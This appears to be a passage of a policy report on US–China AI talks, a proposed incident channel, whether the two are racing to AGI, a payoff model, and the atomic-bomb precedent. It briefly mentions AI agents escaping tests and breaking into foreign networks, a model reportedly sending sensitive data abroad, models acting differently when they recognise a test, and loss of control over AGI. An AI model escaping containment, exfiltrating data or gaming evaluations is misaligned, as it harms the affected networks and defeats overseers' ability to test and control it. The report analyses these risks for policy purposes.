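| Beijing, May 2026 | Trump and Xi | To start a government dialogue | "Guardrails", unspecified |
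| New York, September 2026 | Bessent and He | No published agreement on AI | Uncontrolled AI agents, according to Bessent |
| Washington, September 2026 | Trump and Xi | The dialogue and an incident channel | Xi asked for human control |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Trump and Xi | A human role in major military decisions, according to Bessent | Xi asked for human control |

### How a warning channel would work

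The two governments have not published a procedure for the channel. On 3 October, a week after the White House announced the channel, Bessent was still planning to propose a notification process, according to Brown (2026), in *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*. The leaders seem to have agreed to the channel before their officials had worked out how to use it. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it is unclear which incidents would be serious enough to use the channel, or what each side would tell the other.

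A working version would need at least four steps:

1. A company or agency notices that something has gone wrong, for example that an AI agent has escaped a test and is breaking into foreign networks.
2. It tells its own government, which decides whether to warn the other one.
3. An official contacts a counterpart who is on call at all hours, and explains what happened and which systems are at risk.
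4. The other government alerts the operators of those systems and reports back what they find.

The channel's main benefit would be preventing a dangerous misunderstanding. If an American company's AI agent got into the network of a Chinese power grid, officials in Beijing might take it for an American attack. A quick call with technical details they could check might stop them from retaliating. Berkowitz reports that some people compare the channel to the "red telephone" of the Cold War. But a missile launch is much easier to recognise than an AI incident, and a government that had ordered a cyberattack could use the channel to blame a runaway agent.

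Bessent thinks Beijing is interested because it has realised how powerful its own open-weight models are. He told Axios that Moonshot's Kimi model had sent sensitive Chinese data to Anthropic. A warning after such an incident could help the victim limit the damage, but it couldn't bring back the data. It also couldn't undo the release of a dangerous open model that thousands of people had already downloaded.

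The channel also depends on a government finding out about an incident and wanting to share it. Congress has not yet required American developers to report such incidents. A government that knows about an incident might still withhold a warning that would reveal a secret, such as the recently discovered weaknesses in encryption. The channel also would not stop a laboratory from training a dangerous system.

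### Do the two sides agree on the problem?

Jeffrey Ding, who studies US–China competition in AI at George Washington University, doubts that the two countries are worried about the same risks. He told the New York Times that cooperation on a strategic technology is already hard, and harder without a "clear and harmonised view on what problem we're trying to tackle". American scholars tend to raise AI-designed pathogens, accidental nuclear war and superintelligence, while Chinese researchers and officials have more often raised misinformation and chatbots that get round censorship. Participants in a long-running dialogue between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University tried to write a shared glossary but could not agree on what "loss of control" means.

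Ding spoke before the Beijing summit, and the gap has probably narrowed since. Bessent says the September talks covered uncontrolled agents and the use of AI by non-state actors for cyber or biological attacks. China's safety framework of the same month covers similar dangers. But the disagreement could return when officials have to define what counts as an incident. A Chinese official might want to report a foreign chatbot for spreading banned political content, which an American official would probably call free speech.

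Mistrust is another obstacle. Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University, who supports the talks, says many Chinese scholars think American safety proposals are a trap to slow China down. They point out that Trump has loosened the rules on AI at home. The US also published its rule on rented chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting. According to the Fudan article, chips are the most easily verified test of each side's sincerity. Many American scholars and officials believe China is secretly pursuing superintelligence, though Chinese scholars insist that it is not a focus.

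James Andrew Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis, who has negotiated with China, thinks arms control is the wrong model for now. In China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), he says the two countries see the risks differently and lack the data that arms control negotiations need. He would start with standards and guidelines.

Most supporters of the talks would also settle for less than a treaty. Ding wanted the Beijing summit mainly to signal that cooperation on AI was politically acceptable, which had been in some doubt. Before the summit, Bessent had criticised Senator Bernie Sanders for bringing Chinese and American researchers together in Washington. Within months, Bessent was leading the official talks. Kyle Chan of Brookings thinks approval from the top matters at least as much in China. He suggests "selective sharing", in which the two governments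 begin with incidents that are already public and add more as they gain experience.

At the same Brookings event, Matt Sheehan proposed technical exchanges on loss of control. Researchers could compare methods for testing models that behave differently when they recognise a test, or for building closed test environments that models can't escape. These exchanges are easier to defend than most forms of cooperation, because each country is safer if the other's laboratories can contain their models. But good tests can also help a laboratory improve its models, so officials would have to choose carefully what to share.

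The summits may also help Xi in ways that have little to do with AI. Analysts in AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) think Trump gained little from the three meetings, while Xi improved his standing in the world. The analysts cited in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) saw no breakthrough in the September summit, though they thought the new working groups could stop disputes from escalating.

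### Rival programmes for other countries

The two governments openly disagree about who should write global rules. China's foreign ministry said on 28 September that the United Nations should be the main channel, according to Beijing Review's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote that talks with China "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as quoted in Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026).

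China is also setting up its own international body, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which Premier Li Qiang proposed in July 2025. A year later, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish it, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). Its headquarters will probably be in Shanghai.

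At the same conference, the NDRC and other departments released an action plan for international cooperation. Global Times' *China issues action plan for AI cooperation, development* (2026) lists the plan's eight areas as data, computing power, ecosystems, industrial use, talent, standards, governance and AI ethics. The ethics part promotes AI for the benefit of humanity. The newspaper's summary mentions neither AGI nor limits on powerful models. Much of the plan offers practical help, such as access to computing services and open-source AI, and training for developing countries.

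This offer matches what many governments want. Before the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July, organisers collected more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. A government with few data centres and engineers may reasonably care more about getting AI than about controlling systems that only foreign laboratories can build.

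The American alternative is mainly commercial. In July 2025 Trump ordered an AI export programme in which groups of companies propose complete packages for foreign buyers, including chips, data-centre equipment, models, security and applications. The Commerce Department selects the best proposals, and federal lenders can help finance them. By August 2026 the government had not named any of these packages.

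Diplomacy has moved faster than these sales. Pax Silica, the State Department's initiative on supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths, had 24 signatories after its June summit. At the summit, 34 countries joined the United States in a statement favouring a pro-growth approach to AI.

A country that buys the American package would get better technology but depend on Washington's continued permission. Cameron Kerry of Brookings argued that the June embargo on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models "scorches" the administration's hopes of exporting American AI. A country that downloads a Chinese open-weight model can keep using it whatever Beijing decides later. But the country still needs chips to run the model, and China has few to spare. The UN's scientific panel attributes about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers to the US and 15% to China. Beijing may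 therefore struggle to provide much of the computing its action plan promises.

Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. The US has asked the G20 not to govern AI, so any further agreement there will probably be between the two governments alone.

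## Whether the two countries are racing to AGI

A race is a contest in which two parties each try to reach the same goal first and adjust their pace to each other. The American and Chinese governments compete over AI in many ways that don't meet this definition. If they are racing to AGI, each has a reason to loosen its rules and spend more, and each may do so even if it mistakenly believes they are racing.

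### What would count as a race

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) say a state is racing when its main motive in decisions about frontier AI is to get AGI before others. Such a state avoids anything that might slow its own laboratories and tries to slow its rival's. They also think a race needs a finishing line, which is why nobody talks about a "GDP race". For AGI, they think this line is a decisive strategic advantage, a lead big enough for one state to dominate all the others.

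People who talk about an "AI race" often mean something other than a race to AGI. *Counter considerations on AI arms races* points out that for years it was unclear whether the phrase meant a contest for world domination or ordinary economic competition. People can then mistake evidence of one contest for evidence of another. For example, China's target of 90% uptake for smart devices and agents shows that it wants people to use AI widely, not that it wants to build AGI before OpenAI does.

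| Contest | What winning would mean | Who is clearly taking part |
|---|---|---|
| AGI | Building it first | Several American companies; some Chinese ones say they want AGI |
| Diffusion | Using AI most widely | Both governments |
| Chips | Making or controlling the best ones | Both governments |
| Foreign markets | Getting other countries to build on your models and hardware | Both governments, and companies in both countries |

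American companies fit the definition better than either government does. Several say they want AGI or superintelligence, and they watch one another closely. Arbel and Tokson (2026) note in *The AI Race Isn't Real* that the leading laboratories change places in the rankings about once a month. The companies would probably keep competing even if China dropped out.

Graylin's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* describes the United States as sprinting towards AGI while China pursues a different goal, putting "good enough" AI to use, but this describes the Trump administration poorly. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* quotes Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, calling the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction", and David Sacks saying that America wins if the world runs on American technology. Biden's officials were closer to racing. According to Transformer,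 they came to believe that AGI might arrive suddenly and give its first owner lasting dominance, and they used chip controls to stop China from reaching it first.

### The case for racing

Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, set out the argument for racing, which they call the dominance doctrine. It has three steps:

1. AI systems take over AI research, so even a small lead keeps growing.
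2. The leader uses its AI to develop weapons that rivals can't match, such as huge drone swarms, far better missile defences or cyberattacks that disable an enemy's ability to retaliate.
3. It forces its rivals to end their AI programmes, by threat or by attack, and nobody can challenge it again.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that a lead of only months could be decisive once AI was improving itself. According to TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks*, officials believe that the first country to build AGI might be able to disable a rival's nuclear arsenal.

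If this is right, a country that comes second to an authoritarian state could fall permanently under its control. Dario Amodei of Anthropic therefore proposed in 2024 that democracies work together to get ahead, keep the most important chips from their rivals, and offer AI's benefits to countries that join them.

Supporters of racing also argue that slowing AI down would slow safety research, because researchers need powerful models to study and future models may do much of the research themselves. They add that a country with a comfortable lead could pause to make its systems safe without falling behind, which Aschenbrenner called "cashing in" part of the lead.

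Some of these advocates stand to profit from a race. Aschenbrenner started an investment fund that, according to Transformer, manages over $1.5 billion and mainly invests in energy, chips and data centres. That is a good reason to check what they say about China, but it doesn't affect the argument about AI that improves itself, which looks stronger than it did in 2024. Even *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026), which opposes racing, says that AI coding agents may already show the early stages of self-improvement.

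### Replies to the case for racing

Critics doubt that winning the race would let a country dominate the others. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think that a state might have to be far ahead to do so, with AI at a capability level of 30, say, when its rival's is at 15. Staying that far ahead would be hard because rivals can steal models. The leading companies' security is at only about level two or three on a five-level scale, and a company would need level five to reliably keep out a determined state.

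Rivals can also learn from a product without stealing it. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model that reasoned at length before answering, but kept its methods secret. Arbel and Tokson think competitors learned from the release itself that the approach worked. DeepSeek published a similar model four months later.

However, this evidence comes from a period when people did most of the research. The dominance doctrine predicts that followers will stop catching up once AI does the research, and DeepSeek's speed in 2025 can't show whether that is right. Arbel and Tokson plausibly expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity to limit AI's self-improvement, but nobody has yet seen AI improve itself at full speed. They also concede that leads in advanced lithography and stealth aircraft have lasted for decades.

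Rendall and colleagues warn that the United States could lose the race, provoke a war, or lose control of the AI. A state that expects a rival to dominate it permanently has a strong reason to attack first. They think an attack is unlikely for now, because both countries have nuclear weapons and most leaders regard superintelligence as science fiction. The risk would rise if one side could see that the other's AI was rapidly improving itself. This is a problem for supporters of racing, because the stronger their case that winning would give the United States a decisive advantage, the more reason China has to prevent it by force.

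Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a model from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith to explain the danger of losing control of AI. At any time, developers can safely handle AI up to some level of ability, and safety research gradually raises that level. If the AI's ability is about to pass that level, the developers have to stop, which is very hard to do in a race. Racing also leaves less time for safety research. If it doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of AI systems before a more capable one replaces it.

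Some dangers would remain even if engineers could get AI to do exactly what its owners wanted. A small group could use obedient AI to seize power, or competition could push people to hand more and more decisions to machines. Legislators and diplomats would have to deal with these problems, and better AI won't make them work much faster. The risk of a power grab also weakens the argument for racing to protect democracy. Rendall and colleagues point out that an American monopoly on superintelligence could empower a dictator in the United States.

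Aschenbrenner's plan to spend part of the lead on safety depends on how long the lead is. By one estimate, the best American models are only about three months ahead of the best open Chinese ones. The 60-to-90-day wait that Amodei proposed in November would use up most of that lead. Rendall and colleagues also doubt that the current administration cares enough about safety to give up any of its lead.

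Abiri accepts that the two countries are competing and asks whether weaker safety rules would help either of them. Weaker rules would help only if any lead gained lasted, if safety rules slowed companies substantially, and if the extra speed were worth more to national security than the lost oversight. On the first condition, Abiri cites a performance gap between American and Chinese systems that shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. The evidence on the second is weaker, because much of the research on regulation and innovation concerns environmental rules, which are a doubtful guide to what happens when a government delays a training run. Abiri's argument is also compatible with a country trying to be first while auditing its laboratories.

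### A two-player model

A simple model shows which of these disagreements matter most. In it, each country either restrains its AI development or races, without knowing what the other will do. The table gives invented payoffs, with the American payoff first in each pair.

| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States restrains** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **United States races** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

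Let p be the probability that the United States assigns to China restraining itself. Restraint is then worth 4p to the United States on average, and racing is worth 3p + 1(1 − p), which is 1 + 2p. Restraint is better when 4p is greater than 1 + 2p, which means p is greater than one half. At 60%, restraint is worth 2.4 and racing 2.2, while at 40%, restraint is worth 1.6 and racing 1.8.

If the payoff for racing alone rises from 3 to 5, racing is worth 5p + 1(1 − p), or 1 + 4p, which is always one more than restraint is worth. The United States should then race even if it is certain that China won't. China reasons the same way, and both end up with 1 when they could have had 4. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. They call the first version, in which each side prefers restraint if it trusts the other, a stag hunt.

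China's intentions therefore affect whether Americans should race only if the prize for racing alone is below 4. If the prize is 3.5, restraint is the better choice only if Americans are more than two-thirds sure that China will hold back too. If it is 4 or more, restraint is never the better choice, however sure they are. Proof that Beijing had no AGI programme might persuade someone who puts the prize at 3 to favour restraint, but it shouldn't persuade someone who puts it at 5. Specialists who argue over the Five-Year Plan's clause on general AI disagree about how likely China is to show restraint, while Aschenbrenner's case depends mostly on the size of the prize.

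Whether a country should race can also depend on how dangerous it is for both to race. In the first version, if each country's payoff is below 0 when both race, restraint is better whatever the rival does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum acknowledge that human extinction might be much worse than a rival's dominance, but they leave this out of their payoffs. However, a country that held back could still suffer if its rival lost control of its AGI, so the payoff for restraining alone might also be below 0.

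Their payoffs also fail to justify restraint. They start from a prisoner's dilemma and lower the value of racing until racing alone and mutual restraint both have a payoff of 3. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant choice, but with those numbers racing is still better if there is any chance that the rival will race, and otherwise the two choices are equal. Restraint is the better choice only if the other benefits of cooperation they describe, such as joint safety research, raise the payoff for mutual restraint above 3 and the rival is likely enough to hold back too.

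Graylin objects that countries choose many times and can see what the other does, which makes cooperation easier. Suppose the prize for racing while the other country restrains itself is 5, and China races in every round after the United States first does. Over three rounds, the United States gets 5 + 1 + 1 = 7 by racing from the start, but 4 + 4 + 4 = 12 if both restrain themselves throughout. Cooperation is easiest to sustain if neither side knows which round will be the last. But a decisive advantage would end the game after one win, so repetition helps only if the advocates of racing are wrong that the prize is decisive.

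Governments could also raise p through inspections, which would let each side check on the other, or lower the value of the prize through threats. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues have suggested that states deter one another by threatening to sabotage any project that gets close to superintelligence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this might gain time, but they worry that a government could misjudge what was happening in a rival's data centre and fire missiles at it.

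The model treats each country as a single player, which is its least realistic feature. The US government could choose restraint while American companies kept racing each other. Rendall and colleagues also cite a 2020 study that found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, so an agreement between two governments wouldn't cover them all.

### Whether the race story is American

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, thinks many Americans have misread China's intentions. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, first circulated in May 2025, he wrote that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted in Rendall et al.).

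Chinese texts published since then mostly support his view. The State Council's AI+ opinions of August 2025 set targets for adoption and, according to Transformer, do not refer to AGI or superintelligence. The Five-Year Plan has a single, cautious clause on AGI. The safety framework of September 2026 treats self-improving AI as a risk rather than a goal. None of these texts contains an instruction to reach AGI before the Americans. Beijing's refusal of most H200 chips also suggests it is in no hurry.

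However, people in China also talk about AI as a contest, so "almost entirely" is too strong if it means that only Americans do. Abiri quotes the computer scientist Gao Wen, who wrote in the Party newspaper People's Daily in February 2025 that AI was the "strategic commanding height for competition among major powers". Two months later, Xi told the Politburo to "win the advantage". Both were speaking about AI in general rather than AGI specifically. Some Chinese executives have talked about AGI, and the head of Alibaba has called it his company's primary objective, but they don't speak for the Party.

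The Transformer article is not independent of Ó hÉigeartaigh, because its author was writing a paper with him on the same subject. It also compares the roughly $2 billion that the Chinese developer Zhipu had raised with Microsoft's $13 billion investment in OpenAI. That comparison is out of date, because DeepSeek alone has since raised about $19 billion.

Even if the story of a race is told mainly by Americans, as Ó hÉigeartaigh claims, it could still be true. The two governments' actions are better evidence. In 2025 Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued that there was no race yet because governments were investing little in frontier models, talent still moved between countries, and many of the best models were open. The points about investment and open models still hold. The point about talent was already doubtful, since Chinese authorities had reportedly told leading researchers that year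 to avoid travelling to the United States.

Rendall and colleagues add that a government determined to win would not have loosened its controls on chips, as Washington did with the H200. Washington has since tightened the rules on rented chips, so its policy is more inconsistent than relaxed. American officials adjust their pace to what they believe about China. Trump refused to sign the first draft of his June order because he didn't want to get in the way of the American lead. Chinese officials have reacted strongly to American chip controls, but there is little public sign that they have changed the pace of AGI research in response to American progress. On this evidence, at most one of the two governments, the American one, is racing, and only some of the time.

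### How one side's plan becomes the other's evidence

The two governments could still start a race by talking as if they were in one. *An AI race for strategic advantage* (Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2018) considers the risks of race rhetoric as well as those of an actual race. Arbel and Tokson describe the mechanism as a security dilemma, in which one state takes a defensive step, another sees it as a threat and responds, and both end up less secure.

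Transformer traces American fears of losing an AI race back to China's 2017 plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. In 2021 an official US commission, chaired by Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt, said that China's plans "should concern all Americans". It recommended a fivefold increase in the Pentagon's AI spending and tighter controls on chipmaking equipment. The US imposed broad chip controls in 2022. China's national chip fund predates the commission's report, but an American reader could take the money China added to it in 2024 as proof that the commission had been right.

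In the two-player model, each alarming document from one country lowers the other's estimate of p. Suppose both countries start with an estimate of 60% and restrain. A new Chinese plan then lowers the American estimate to 40%, and the United States begins to race. China notices, lowers its own estimate and races too. Each country now gets a payoff of 1 instead of a possible 4, although neither wanted to race at the start.

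Officials and companies can cite a rival's progress to argue for looser rules as well as more spending. After DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, Sacks said the model showed that Trump had been right to revoke Biden's executive order on AI, which had "hamstrung" American companies. Opponents of a 2024 California bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, paid for the website that carried this warning.

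The same effect is harder to show in China. Regulators dropped a blanket licensing requirement from their draft rules on generative AI in 2023. Abiri links the change to competition with other countries, but concedes that the evidence about Beijing's motives is circumstantial. At a meeting in Shanghai in 2025, one Chinese participant complained that the first line of Trump's action plan made life very hard for people in China who wanted safety guardrails. China has since expanded its safety framework, so supporters of guardrails haven't lost the argument. American policy has probably affected China's spending on chips more than its safety rules.

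Some people may exaggerate the threat on purpose. According to a New Yorker report that Transformer cites, Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials in 2017 of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars in public funding to match it. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

### The atomic bomb as a precedent

The real Manhattan Project also began with fear of a rival. Chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and the following August Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that fission might lead to extremely powerful bombs. The fear that Germany would build one first was reasonable, because Germany still had many leading physicists. But in 1942 German officials concluded that a bomb was unlikely to be ready in time to affect the war, so they kept the work small, and Germany never built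 a working reactor.

The Americans found this out late, in November 1944, when an Allied intelligence mission discovered papers in Strasbourg indicating that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. The American project did not slow down, and by then its leaders were planning to use the weapon against Japan. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Los Alamos laboratory around the end of the year because he thought the work no longer had a reason, but almost all his colleagues stayed. They tested the first bomb in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered. The Soviet Union, which had spies in the project, tested its own in 1949.

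Misreading a rival can matter long after the mistake is corrected. American leaders in 1942 couldn't safely assume that Germany would fail to build an atomic bomb, and coming second to Hitler would have been terrible, so racing was defensible. By 1944 the Manhattan Project had its own staff, factories and purposes, and evidence that Germany was far from a bomb wasn't enough to stop it. The project also gave the Soviet Union something to copy.

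*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) suggests how a government AGI project might avoid this kind of momentum. One unit would track what adversaries were doing. A board of technical experts, with legal authority from Congress, could block the project from training a new model. Leaders would decide in advance which risks would make them stop, and would stay willing to abandon the goal of building AGI quickly. However, the tracking unit would have a conflict of interest, because reporting that the rival wasn't racing would undermine the case for the project that employed its staff.

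The analogy with the bomb fails in several ways. The Allies knew little about German physics during the war, whereas anyone can download the best open Chinese models and test them. Americans are therefore less likely to be badly wrong about China's abilities than about its intentions. China is also much closer behind the United States than Germany was, and some Chinese companies say they want AGI. An analyst who dismissed China because Germany's bomb program turned out to be harmless could make the opposite mistake and underestimate a rival.

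AGI also differs from the atomic bomb as a technology. Everyone could tell when the bomb worked, but experts may disagree for years about whether a system counts as AGI. A bomb does nothing until someone uses it, whereas a country that built AGI first could lose control of it. An atomic bomb also has to be built deliberately, while a Chinese company might reach AGI even if Beijing was mainly interested in using AI in factories and phones. American officials would then have been right to worry about China, even though they had misjudged its government's plan.
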